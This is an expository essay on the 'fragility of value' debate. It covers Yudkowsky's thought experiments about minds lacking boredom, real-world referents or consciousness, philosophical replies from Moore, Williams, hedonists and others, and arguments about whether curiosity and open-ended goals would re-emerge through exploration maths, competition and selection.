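# The fragility of value and what descendants with slightly changed values would keep

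## The fragility claim and the opposing view

The fragility of value is the claim that a future strongly shaped by slightly wrong values would be worth little by human standards. It comes from *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay for the blog Overcoming Bias by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. The claim applies to any descendants, meaning whoever comes after us and shapes the future, whether they are biological humans, software copies of human brains, or other artificial minds. People who reject it think value is robust, meaning that descendants who cared about somewhat different things would still keep much of what humans care about.

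### What Yudkowsky claimed

Yudkowsky wrote that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" if it lacks "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards people use to criticise and revise their morals, as when someone drops an old rule about whom to marry because it conflicts with a more general idea of fairness. Descendants could therefore reject much of what people now believe and still keep this inheritance, provided some higher standard that people already hold led them to do so.

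Yudkowsky is happy for the future to look unfamiliar. He pictures a galaxy of beings who look nothing like him, trade in goods he cannot imagine and live lives whose stories he could not follow, and he says this is what the future looks like "if things go right". But such a future has to be made by beings who want it. The "cosmopolitan" who says we should let the future go its own way, and not tie it to the prejudices of one species of ape, is relying on a taste for variety and strange minds that only some humans have. A paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an alien agent, takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips.

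The fragility argument is roughly that valuable things appear because some agent that values them acts to bring them about. The standard for what counts as valuable is physically stored in human brains, and not every possible mind has it. If the agents who control the future lose enough of that standard, nobody will be left who wants to restore it. They will then use the universe for other things, most of which are dull by human standards.

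The opening premise is the least secure. Natural selection had no values, yet it produced creatures who love their friends and get bored. Yudkowsky acknowledges this when he writes of evolution's "morally miraculous stupidity", so he has to hold that nobody should count on the same luck twice. The argument also assumes that if nobody aims at human goods, almost none of them will exist. That is true only if such goods are rare among the things that descendants would make for their own reasons.

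Even if value is fragile, the future could still be good, because a narrow target can still be likely to be hit if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. But engineers could crash and try again, whereas Yudkowsky worries that a civilisation that had lost the relevant part of its values would not recognise its failure or want to correct it.

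### Complexity and fragility

The fragility claim usually appears alongside another, the complexity of value, and the two are easily confused. The encyclopedia of LessWrong, the forum that has hosted much of this debate, defines complexity of value as the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, so the thesis is that no short rule sums up what people care about. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky puts this in engineering terms. If programmers wanted an AI to do the right thing with no further look at humans once it is built, they would have to put a large amount of data into its preferences, and an AI that wanted only simple things would not act acceptably.

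The usual support for the complexity of value is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. It includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love and friendship, a just distribution of goods, achievement, freedom, peace, adventure and novelty, and a good reputation. The list ends in "etc.", which the LessWrong entry calls the tricky part because a great many values may be missing. A hedonist will reply that everything else on the list matters only for the pleasure it brings, and a list cannot refute that. The entry also allows that only some of these values may matter morally, and that those could be simple enough to state.

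The fragility thesis is that losing even a small part of human values could lead to results most people would find unacceptable. The LessWrong entry compares this to dialing a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

Complexity is how much there is to get right, and fragility is how much is lost when some of it is wrong. Neither implies the other. A photograph is a large file that survives thousands of wrong pixels, while a four-digit PIN fails if one digit is wrong. The telephone number analogy shows what fragility would be like, but it gives no reason to think that value is more like a telephone number than a postal address, where the letter usually arrives even if the sender misspells the street.

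Yudkowsky also qualified the claim in a way that later arguments often drop. "Not every single blow will shatter all value", he wrote, but more than one possible single blow would. His candidates are the loss of boredom, of the link between feelings and the real events they are about, and of conscious experience. Taken literally, this claim is quite modest. It requires only two or more components whose loss is fatal, and it leaves open that descendants could lose many of the others with a tolerable loss of value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), notes that Yudkowsky has at times gone further. In the stronger version, if someone begins to mutate an exact, thousand-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI then creates drops quickly. Evidence that a few losses would be fatal does not support this broader claim that almost any small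 change would be.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that the standard examples are typical, since each removes something entirely. She thinks values learned imperfectly from people might be slightly off throughout and still lead to a future we would call wonderful. The economist Robin Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, attributes part of the alarm about AI to simple fear of change and argues that the values of future humans would move far from ours even if nobody built AI.

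### The basic terms

Terminal values are things people value for their own sake, and instrumental values are things they value as means to something else. In Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), a man wants to give his sister penicillin because he wants to save her life. If he came to believe that penicillin would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her.

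Yudkowsky makes the distinction exact with an idealised decision-maker. It has a set of possible actions, a set of possible outcomes, a utility function U that scores each outcome, and a function P that gives the probability of each outcome o if it takes action a. For every action it works out the expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o,

and it takes the action with the highest total. Terminal values sit in U. Instrumental values have no separate place in the formula at all. They come out of P, the beliefs about what leads to what, and they change whenever those beliefs change.

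Descendants who are good at finding out facts will recover any instrumental value that they lost but still have a use for, but they will not recover a lost terminal value this way, because U is not a belief and evidence does not correct it. Real people do not separate ends from means as neatly as the formula does. Yudkowsky concedes that the brain jumbles the two together, and that freedom, for instance, might be an end for one person and a means for another. It can therefore be hard to say whether descendants who cared less about freedom had lost part of what matters or had found another way to achieve it. Only terminal values should count towards the worth of a future because, as LessWrong's entry on the distinction explains, a total that included the means could count some of the value twice.

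Optimisation means steering the world towards states that rank high by some standard. The fewer states it leaves likely, the stronger it is. A shopper who takes the first decent coat optimises weakly, while one who searches every shop in the country for the warmest coat optimises hard and may end up with one that is far too bulky.

Value drift is gradual change in what a society or a lineage of minds cares about. Within a few generations, for example, most people in many countries stopped believing that a wife should obey her husband. Whether an earlier generation should regret such a change depends on its values on reflection, which are the values an agent would endorse after learning and thinking as much as it wished. Suppose a great-grandfather believed that wives should obey their husbands. If he would have changed his mind after enough long talks with his great-granddaughters, the drift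 went against his opinions but agreed with his values on reflection. If no amount of talk would have persuaded him, the drift made the world worse by his own values.

An emulation is a working software copy of a particular human brain, which its owner could duplicate and run at different speeds. A firm might run a thousand copies of one good accountant. Emulations are a useful case because they start with all of a particular person's values, so any value missing later must have been lost through drift or through selection among the copies.

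### By whose standard

"Worth" in this debate means worth by human standards. If a paperclip maximiser had a view, it would presumably rate a universe of paperclips very highly, but that rating would not give the universe worth in this sense.

A future can score well by human values even if it contains things no human would have thought of, as Yudkowsky's own strange galaxy does. Choosing human values as the measure therefore doesn't settle the argument in his favour, because minds with different values need not score badly. Grace applies the same standard when she expects that we might recognise the future of imperfectly aligned minds as a utopia. She and Yudkowsky disagree about how far the score falls when values shift a little. The definition leaves that open, since the answer depends on the world and on the shape of human values.

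Human standards also vary somewhat from person to person. Some of Carlsmith's friends endorse endlessly repeating the best experience, or living in an experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience you like without contact with reality. On Yudkowsky's account, people with these values would ruin the future if they controlled it. They and Yudkowsky might come to agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith regards this as a strong and convenient hypothesis that still lacks a defence. Without it, "human standards" has to mean either the standards of particular humans or the standards all humans share.

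There is a further question of what "almost nothing" amounts to. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), offer a way to put numbers on it. They give extinction, with no morally valuable successor, a value of 0. They give the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The value of any other future is then the probability p at which getting that future for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with chance p of the best feasible future and chance 1 − p of extinction. A future worth 0.3 is one that you should hope to swap for a coin toss between the best and nothing. (Some moral views refuse to compare futures in this way, and the measure does not apply to them.)

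On this scale, a future can score low and still be lovely. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that if only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value, then a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction is better than a guarantee of many futures that seem truly wonderful. Yudkowsky described a future that was "dull" and "pointless" and whose loss you would not mourn, which is a much harsher verdict than "far short of the best". Showing that drifted descendants would miss nine tenths of the achievable value would not show that their world was dull, and Grace could be right about her imperfect utopia even if it scored 0.1. Some of the disagreement may arise because people have these different verdicts in mind.

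### What the answer depends on

Once the standard is fixed, the answer depends on which part of value changes, how hard descendants pursue the changed values, and how separate goods add up to the worth of a whole future.

Frankena's list includes both reputation and consciousness, but ceasing to care about one's reputation is a different sort of loss from the end of consciousness. It also matters whether a value disappears or only counts for somewhat less than before. A value disappears in each of Yudkowsky's examples, but the gradual drift that Hanson describes might only weaken one.

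Small differences in values may have little visible effect unless someone pursues those values to an extreme. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians want the least suffering, so both will pay for a dentist. But Carlsmith observes that, given control of everything within reach, the classical utilitarian would seek a universe of bliss and the negative utilitarian would seek nothingness. Descendants who never pursue their values that far, or who lack the power to, might only ever face choices in which acting on their values would be much the same as acting on ours.

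How much descendants would lose by neglecting one good depends on how goods combine. Suppose five goods make a future worth having, and descendants achieve four completely and the fifth at a tenth of its possible level. If the worth of the whole is the average of the five, the future scores 0.82, a modest loss. If it is the product, the model MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, the future scores 0.1. Yudkowsky's claim requires something close to the product, at least for the goods whose loss he thinks would be fatal.

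## Thought experiments that remove one part of human values

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky uses three thought experiments to argue that losing some single components of human values would make the future worthless. A component is one of the several things humans value for its own sake. In each experiment, he imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks one component, and considers what it would do with the universe. He expects readers to find the resulting future worthless. Their reaction is the only evidence for his claim, so it matters exactly what they are reacting to.

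### A mind without boredom

Yudkowsky uses "boredom" to mean the desire not to do the same thing over and over. He imagines a mind that lacks only this desire. It still likes things such as pleasure, beauty and company, so it works out which experience is best and replays it until the end of time, as far into space as it can reach. He also describes a version in which the mind takes stars apart for raw materials and builds civilisations of people who all have the most exciting experience possible, again and again.

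Yudkowsky thinks the experience would be well worth having once. The future seems worthless because, intuitively, the second copy of the experience adds much less than the first, and the billionth adds nothing.

Why would such a mind never move on? Anyone who has to choose repeatedly faces a trade-off between exploring, which means trying new options in case one is better, and exploiting, which means using the best option found so far. A tourist with a week in a strange town should try several restaurants early on and spend the last evenings at the favourite. An agent with no taste for novelty explores only while the search is likely to pay for itself. If it has all of time ahead of it, it will spend nearly all of that time exploiting. Humans go on looking for new things after the search has stopped paying, because they like novelty for its own sake. (Whether the usefulness of exploring would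 bring something like boredom back is a separate dispute.)

Human boredom also depends on what counts as doing the same thing again. In a companion essay on boredom, Yudkowsky points out that nobody should get bored with breathing, or with changing their beliefs in response to evidence. But playing one level of Super Mario Brothers for ever would be boring even if the pixels had a slightly different colour each time. His rule of thumb is that very low-level activities, such as breathing, and very high-level ones, such as thinking, may repeat, while those in between should keep teaching us something. Aliens could therefore have a sort of boredom and still play the same game for ever, if a new shade of pixel were enough to keep them interested. Grace's complaint about deleting a value entirely doesn't apply to this example, because the aliens still have a form of boredom.

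The replay case may change more than the mind's capacity for boredom, though. A mind with nearly all human values presumably still wants knowledge, and it cannot add to its knowledge by learning the same thing twice, so it should want to keep learning new things even if repetition never bored it. Yudkowsky could answer that the mind might make a great discovery, erase the memory and make it again, since without boredom the second time would be worth as much as the first. Perhaps, but then the mind must care about the act of discovering and not about how much it ends up knowing, which is a second change to its values. Frankena's list includes knowledge, achievement and adventure separately from novelty, and it is hard to see how a mind could want all three and spend eternity on a replay.

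### Feelings that are not about anything

Yudkowsky next imagines a mind that knows almost everything about which feelings humans most enjoy, but not that those feelings should be about anything. It becomes its own experience machine, feeling that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend when none of this has happened. He says the future would have been good if the mind had wanted both the feelings and the real events.

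This thought experiment involves two intuitions. One is that a life full of false beliefs is missing something, however it feels. The other is again the dislike of repetition, because Yudkowsky adds that this future is boring and the mind only feels that it is meeting incredible novelty. To test the first intuition fairly, we would have to give the mind plenty of variety in its illusions and check whether the future still seemed worthless.

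The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a similar test in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He imagines one person who spends eternity enjoying the most beautiful scenery and the most admirable company imaginable, none of which exists. False beliefs usually lead to disappointment, so Moore makes the illusion complete and permanent. Real friends would also be good in themselves, so he sets their absence aside and asks whether the universe would be worse merely because the person is mistaken. He thinks it would, and calls it "greatly inferior" to a universe in which the scenery and the friends are real.

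But greatly inferior does not mean worthless. Moore also says that contemplating beautiful qualities with a fitting emotion is a great good, even if the person wrongly believes that they exist. He ranks knowingly imagining something beautiful above being fooled by it, so a mind that knew it was dreaming would do somewhat better than Yudkowsky's. Moore therefore agrees with Yudkowsky that value is lost, but thinks the loss is smaller. Surveys about experience machines could measure how many people would agree with either of them.

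### Discoveries with nobody there

The remaining case is the reverse, a mind that values everything humans value except conscious experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but there is no one to savour them. The intuition is that nothing is good unless it is good for someone, or at least noticed by someone. Yudkowsky writes that a universe with no one to witness it "might as well not be".

This time Moore agrees with Yudkowsky. He allows that a beautiful thing nobody sees may have some value, but says it is negligible compared with the value of seeing it. People who think that only pleasure matters will agree with both of them, since a universe without consciousness contains no pleasure. This is probably the most widely shared of Yudkowsky's value judgements in these thought experiments.

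The thought experiment is weaker as a description of something that could happen. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't quite know it to be possible, because consciousness still confuses him. If a mind must be conscious to make important discoveries, descendants could not lose consciousness and keep making them.

Consciousness is also an odd thing to count as one component, because love, friendship, happiness and the enjoyment of beauty all need somebody to feel them. A universe without it would lose a large part of Frankena's list at once, so the comparison to a telephone number with one wrong digit fits this case poorly.

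### Sympathy, boredom and consciousness

Yudkowsky's essay on boredom lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human qualities that matter most. He calls making such a list a fool's errand, partly because nobody knows how the rest of human nature would change if a single emotion disappeared. He says that if we lose any one of the three, we lose most of the expected value of the future.

He adds that if an alien species independently evolved just these few qualities, we might even want to be friends with them. This is a large concession, because the aliens might have no music, no jokes and no interest in fair shares, and their civilisation could still be worth visiting. On this account, a good future depends heavily on a few qualities and could lack many of the others.

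Yudkowsky doesn't give sympathy a thought experiment of its own, but one could imagine conscious, curious people who lead rich and varied lives and do not care at all what happens to anyone else. Some would live wonderfully while others suffered and the neighbours looked on. This future would not be dull, and it might contain a great deal of joy. Most people would probably sooner call it cruel than empty. So even if Yudkowsky is right that losing sympathy would be a disaster, it would be a different sort of disaster from a universe of replays, and "almost nothing of worth" may be the wrong description.

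### How one missing part can cost so much

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore argues that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and he calls such wholes organic. If the future is a whole of this kind, losing one good could reduce its value by far more than that good is worth by itself.

His example is the consciousness of a beautiful object. The object has little value if nobody is aware of it. Consciousness by itself doesn't seem to be worth much either, since people are conscious of all sorts of dull things. Yet to be conscious of something beautiful is very valuable. With made-up numbers, and v for value:

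v(unseen object) = 1

v(bare consciousness) = 1

v(consciousness of the object) = 100

Taking consciousness away lowers the value from 100 to 1, a loss of 99, although consciousness was worth only 1 on its own. Yudkowsky's universe of unenjoyed discoveries is a larger example of the same loss. Moore thinks true belief similarly has little or no value by itself but makes the enjoyment of beauty or of another person much better, which is why he rates the eternal illusion lower.

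Moore adds that such a part is not just a means to the whole. When the part disappears, what remains is not the thing that had the value, so descendants who no longer cared about the part could only make a different good. This doesn't show that the different good would be poor, because Moore allows that a thing that loses some of its qualities may be worth as much as the original, or more.

Organic unities therefore show how a single loss could be ruinous, but not that any particular loss would be. The conclusion in the example depends entirely on the figure of 100, which comes from the same kind of intuition that the thought experiments appeal to. Heathwood (2013) notes in *Organic Unities* that an ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful. People can therefore be wrong about which parts they would be better off without. Heathwood also discusses malicious pleasure. Being pleased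 is good, but being pleased by someone else's suffering seems at least as bad as the suffering. If descendants lost their sympathy and came to enjoy cruelty, their pleasures would make the future worse.

Another of Heathwood's examples concerns boredom. Some philosophers hold that a life of varied days is better than one in which every day is the same, even if each day is equally good on its own. Critics reply that variety is merely useful, and that the repetitive life may seem worse to us because a lack of variety causes boredom.

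Yudkowsky's replay challenges that reply, because the mind in it never gets bored. If the critics are right, nothing of value is lost in the replay, and we dislike it because we imagine how we would feel in that mind's place. If the replay still seems bad after we correct for this, that is some evidence that variety matters for its own sake. But it is very hard to tell by introspection whether we have made the correction.

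*On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on the principle of organic unities, and Heathwood describes a way to do without it in at least some cases. We could say that being pleased has no value by itself, and that only a more complex state does, such as being pleased by a particular fact. The value of the whole is then the sum of the values of these complex states. But if the valuable state is "being pleased by a discovery that one really made", the mind with empty feelings still has none of that value. The fragility argument requires that the value belong to the combination, and people can believe that whether or not they think values add up.

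### What a hedonist would say

A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter for well-being, can reject two of Yudkowsky's three verdicts. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), Ben Bramble defines hedonism as the view that any two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains during their lives must be equally well off in their lives as a whole. On this view, someone who only feels loved is as well off as someone who is loved, if the feelings match. A universe of replays of the best experience is also close to ideal for a hedonist, if each replay brings the same pleasure as the first.

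Hedonists don't have to accept the replay. Bramble, who is a hedonist, thinks purely repeated pleasures add nothing to a person's life. But if repeated pains also add nothing, a thousand years of the same torture is no worse than a short bout of it. Bramble could say that repeated pains do count, but he would then have to explain why pleasures are different.

The same disagreement came up on LessWrong when someone suggested that people might one day edit boredom out of their lives. *Against Against Boredom*, a post written in response, uses a toy model in which an agent tries to maximize V, the number of future states it can reach. At each step the agent feels a reward equal to the change in V plus a constant c, so once V stops rising, it feels only c from then on. The post suggests that humans have a strongly negative c, which is why being stuck is so unpleasant. Making c positive would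 make the agent blissful while stuck but would not raise V. The post concludes that removing boredom would be wrong because it would improve our feelings but not our well-being.

A hedonist will say that the model assumes the answer, because it treats V as well-being and the reward as a mere perception of it. In the comments, the person who made the original suggestion argued that the returns to growth might one day become too small to justify the pleasure people gave up for it. That seems right if pleasure is what matters.

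Hedonists can still think value is fragile. A hedonist could say that Yudkowsky's ideal future falls well short of the best because it devotes a lot of its resources to variety and real events. A hedonist would also consider the future ruined if descendants stopped caring about pleasure. The two sides may agree that some single loss would ruin the future but disagree about which one. Yudkowsky's thought experiments won't settle that disagreement, since the hedonist already knows what the replay involves and thinks it is good.

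### Williams on the tedium of living for ever

Yudkowsky thinks boredom protects the future, but the philosopher Bernard Williams thought boredom would ruin an endless life. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play, who takes an elixir of life and, by Williams's count, has been 42 years old for 300 years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened to her. She says singing and silence are the same in the end, refuses to take the elixir again, and dies.

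Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, explains the argument behind the story. Williams distinguishes two kinds of desire. A conditional desire is for something you want if you are going to be alive, such as a good meal or a roof over your head. A categorical desire, which might be to finish a book or fight for justice, gives you a reason to be alive, and Williams argues that only desires of this kind can make it worth going on.

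Williams argues that you have a reason to live to some distant date only if the person alive then is you and that person's life offers something to the categorical desires you have now. He thinks being the same person requires keeping some of those desires. Nobody can meet both conditions for ever, he argues, because desires that stay the same will eventually stop motivating you, and if new ones replace them, the person who enjoys the later life will not be you.

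If Williams is right, immortal descendants who can get bored will end up like Makropulos, and removing their boredom may lead to the replay. But Yudkowsky is writing about a whole civilisation, which can keep producing new people to whom everything is new. "Boredom" also covers both a preference for novelty and the misery of not getting any, and it may be possible to keep the preference and avoid most of the misery. One commenter on *Against Against Boredom* compares boredom to pain, saying that we don't have to remove people's ability to feel pain if we can build a world where nothing painful happens to them.

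Yudkowsky describes a similar small fear that if he ever fully understood how intelligence works, every new problem would look like the same old procedure and no novelty would be left. He calls this a nightmare rather than a prediction, and thinks a mind that could edit itself might reasonably choose not to get bored with its own basic workings.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply most directly to Williams in *Immortality and Boredom* (2014). They suspect that people who share his view picture the projects of a life as books in a large but finite library, which an immortal reader would eventually finish. But people keep writing new novels, new diseases keep appearing, and there are always new people to befriend. Some pleasures also don't fade with repetition. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it.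 They reject the suggestion that we would get everything there is to get out of great paintings after seeing enough of them, because art gives us more than information. They compare art to friendship, since nobody says, "I've had many friends and I've got what there is to get out of them."

This reply is also a problem for Yudkowsky. He counts an activity as novel only if it teaches new insights, and Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think this kind of standard is too narrow to capture what people get from art and from one another. Plenty of people happily play the same racing game a thousand times. They may notice something new on each lap, but if that counts as novelty, it is so easy to find that losing the taste for it is harder to imagine. A future could be much more repetitive than Yudkowsky's rule allows and still be good.

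The repeatable pleasures Fischer has in mind are varied and spread out over time, so the reply doesn't defend the replay. He and Mitchell-Yellin describe someone who has good meals and beautiful music every week and great sex once a month, for ever. They agree that this life lacks much of what people care about, including love, friendship, achievement and helping others, but they still think the person would have a reason to carry on living. As with Moore's eternal illusion, a future can lack several very important things and still be worth something.

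Williams's claim may also be true of some people and false of others. Gorman defends a weaker version, on which a few people with special psychological features might enjoy living for ever, but no one has good reason to bet on being one of them. Mitchell-Yellin has since argued that an immortal would have less to fear from repetition than from changes in the world that took away the things they valued. In *Should You Choose to Live Forever*, a book-length debate between Cave and Fischer, Cave still counts boredom among the problems and Fischer still thinks that a radically longer life could be desirable.

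### From three cases to a general claim

Yudkowsky's modest claim requires at least two losses that would each, alone, leave the future worthless. Almost anyone would consider the loss of consciousness a good candidate, if it can happen without the loss of intelligence. The eternal illusion is a doubtful one, because Moore shares the intuition and still finds great goods there. Many people would find the endless replay worthless, though some hedonists would welcome it. The modest claim holds for people who share Yudkowsky's reaction to the replay.

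The cases give weaker support to the broader claim about small changes. Yudkowsky picked them because they turn out badly, and removing other values gives milder results. If descendants loved, explored and made music but never found anything funny, that would be a sad loss, but few people would say that such a future might as well not happen. Nobody has tested human values one by one in this way, and since Frankena's list ends in "etc.", it isn't clear what a complete test would involve. We therefore cannot infer from these thought experiments what share of possible losses would make the future worthless.

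We can also learn very little from these thought experiments about values that weaken without disappearing. Someone half as prone to boredom as we are might want to hear a song a thousand times before asking for another. A galaxy of such people would have fewer songs than we would like, but it would still have a lot of music.

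## Whether novelty-seeking would return by itself

The endless replay would last only if a mind without boredom never developed it. Many people object that boredom is so useful that a capable mind should acquire it, and that more restless minds would replace any that didn't. An animal that never tired of one berry bush would starve when the bush was bare, and a firm that never tired of one design would lose to a rival with a better one. On this view, the loss of novelty-seeking would be temporary.

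Yudkowsky expected this objection and answered briefly in *Value is Fragile* that an agent stops exploring once exploring no longer helps it achieve its goals. We can calculate how soon that happens in simple cases.

### How much exploring pays

Suppose an agent has a million choices to make among 100 options, each with a fixed payoff that a single try reveals. It can try every option once in 100 choices, then use the other 999,900, or 99.99% of the total, to repeat the best one. If it has a billion choices, it still needs only 100 for exploring, so it can use all the extra choices to repeat the best option.

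A long future does make an agent more willing to try long shots. Let c be what it expects to lose on this choice by trying something unknown, p the chance that the unknown option turns out better than the best one so far, g the improvement if it does, and T the number of choices left afterwards. The try is worth making if

p × g × T > c.

If c and g are equal and p is one in a thousand, the agent should try an untested option whenever more than a thousand choices remain, but it only has to try each option once.

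The supply of new experiences might be endless, but an agent could still do best to stop exploring. Suppose each new experience is worth somewhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. After n tries the best so far will be worth n/(n + 1) on average, so each further try adds less. An agent with N choices to make that samples for a while and then repeats its favourite does best to sample about √(2N) experiences. For a million choices that is about 1,400 tries, or 0.14% of the total. For a trillion choices it is about 1.4 million tries, but only 0.00014% of the total. A civilisation that chose this way would explore for a long time, then repeat its favourite experience for vastly longer.

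Yudkowsky's answer depends on the returns to searching levelling off. Suppose instead that payoffs have no ceiling, and an option twice as good is always four times as rare. The best payoff found then grows with the square root of the number of tries, and the agent should spend a third of its choices exploring, however many it has. Most of its future would still be repetition, but exploring with a third of the universe would produce a lot of novelty. Returns very plausibly level off for paperclips, since physics presumably limits how many you can make from a ton of steel, but this is less obvious for experiences.

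Exploring also continues if the payoffs change. Suppose all 100 payoffs change after every 1,000 choices. An agent that tries every option after each change spends 10% of its choices exploring for as long as the payoffs keep changing. It might do better to try fewer options each time, but it should keep trying some. If the payoffs change after every choice, exploring is pointless again, because what the agent learns is out of date before it can be used.

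Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether agents explore when they get no bonus for it. They trained a language model to choose between three slot machines, rewarding it only for its winnings. The odds stayed fixed for a number of rounds, then changed. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is always knowing the best machine, the agent scored 0.70 when the odds lasted 30 rounds on average, 0.33 when they lasted three, and 0.04 when they changed every round. It also did no better than chance when its memory was very short. Its choices were varied early in a run and became more predictable as it gained experience.

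The critics are therefore right that a mind can explore without having a taste for it. The experiment is weaker evidence about a world that changes too fast, because no strategy can beat chance when the odds change every round. Strategies with exploration built in did no better there. The agent's growing predictability also fits Yudkowsky's account, since it chose the other machines less often as it learned which one paid.

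### Useful curiosity and the love of novelty

Yudkowsky gives a fuller reply in his essay *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). He expects a paperclip maximiser to begin with a great deal of research into better ways to harvest stars and make paperclips. As the research yields less, the maximiser gradually shifts its resources to the best known method. Humans are different because evolution gave them a liking for novelty itself, much as it gave them a liking for sex that persists when they use birth control. In the expected utility formula, the maximiser's curiosity comes from P, its beliefs about what research will bring, and ends when those beliefs change, whereas some human curiosity is part of U, the utility function.

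Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a mind without this taste would not decide to acquire it. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare doing so to taking a drug that delights you whenever you open a car door. You already open car doors when you need to get in, and the drug might lead you to spend all afternoon opening and closing one.

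A mind without curiosity can still explore by calculating the value of information. It could even make lucky finds that seem to need real curiosity, such as treasure under an odd patch of soil, if it noticed that poking at odd things has sometimes led to useful discoveries and set aside some time for doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies. It might use one galaxy to try every plausible recipe, then turn the rest into the tastiest cheesecake it found.

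The human love of novelty was a by-product of selection for something else, and training might produce it in an AI the same way. *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020) describes a search through many small programs for one that gives a learning agent a useful extra reward for exploring. The paper's hypothesis is that curiosity evolved in a similar way, as a means of encouraging exploration early in life. An agent trained like this could go on enjoying novelty long after exploring had stopped being useful.

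Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models may end up with some useful strategies mixed into their terminal values, as humans did. They doubt the result would look much like human curiosity, and they think an AI might well replace such a drive with a more efficient calculation. That seems right for a drive the AI regards as a tool. But an AI that values novelty for its own sake has as much reason to keep that value as a paperclip maximiser has to keep wanting paperclips.

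People disagree about how likely training is to produce such a drive. Soares argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that an AI will need to do what curiosity makes humans do, but won't necessarily care about curiosity. One commenter replied that this doesn't explain how the AI becomes clever enough to plan its own exploring. In the commenter's view, a drive to explore is such a good way to learn that powerful minds will have one unless somebody works hard to leave it out.

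Another commenter there thought curiosity depends on limits that animals have and machines may lack. A kitten has to learn to pounce by playing because no adult cat can copy the skill into its brain. A robot cat could start with the trained network of every robot cat before it. A large fleet of robots that pooled their experience might explore best if each robot stuck to one theory until it succeeded or broke, which looks like the opposite of curiosity. Descendants who can copy what they know would therefore face less pressure to be curious than our ancestors did.

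### Rivals and a changing world

The critics' main answer is that the search need not end. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* argued that the paperclip maximiser stops exploring only because Yudkowsky chose an example in which it runs out of places to look. The commenter considers boredom a universal instrumental value, because any efficient searcher avoids staying in one spot while most of the space is unexplored. Other critics say that fruit flies and coastguards search in similar patterns because those patterns are efficient. That may be so, but an efficient search can still end when it succeeds, as a coastguard's does when it finds the boat.

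Competition is a better reason to expect endless searching. If your rivals keep inventing new methods, the payoffs keep changing, and yesterday's best method stops being the best. Some critics on LessWrong therefore think Yudkowsky's argument applies only to a single AI that takes over before anyone can compete with it. They expect that in a world of many minds, only those that keep learning will stay powerful.

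Competition seems to produce variety in nature. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, gives the example of plankton. A great many kinds coexist, with no single winner, even though they compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. When one species spreads, others gain by evolving ways to counter it, so its advantage shrinks. Millidge calls play and curiosity simple exploration drives, and thinks a society of competing AIs might develop values we would recognise.

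An experiment with competing programs, however, suggests that competition may not sustain novelty. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) used a language model to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer. In each round, the model had to produce a new program that could beat its predecessors. This is close to a pure arms race, and the game is rich enough in principle to support an endless one. Yet the programs tended to converge on a single general-purpose way of behaving, much as eyes evolved separately in insects and mammals.

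Core War is a small world, and a richer one might have room for more strategies. But neither the plankton nor the programs have any interest in novelty. The new plankton came from evolution, and the new programs from a language model. A lineage can keep changing forever even if each member does the same thing all its life. If descendants are like that, rivalry will produce new weapons and new kinds of descendant, but perhaps none of those descendants would enjoy new things, such as a new song.

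### Would selection favour open-ended goals?

Some writers have recently gone beyond the argument from usefulness, claiming that selection would change what minds ultimately want. They challenge the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of almost any intelligence can have almost any goal. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), a writer who posts as lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but argues that among minds that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals involve becoming more intelligent and keeping their options open should outlast those whose goals don't.

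Part of the reason is that a narrow goal takes effort to keep. As a mind's understanding of physics changes, it has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip and turn down improvements to itself that would weaken its devotion to paperclips. An earlier post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, puts more weight on the resources used to make the paperclips. It argues that an AI that didn't make them would get better at surviving and displace the ones that did. The post compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point.

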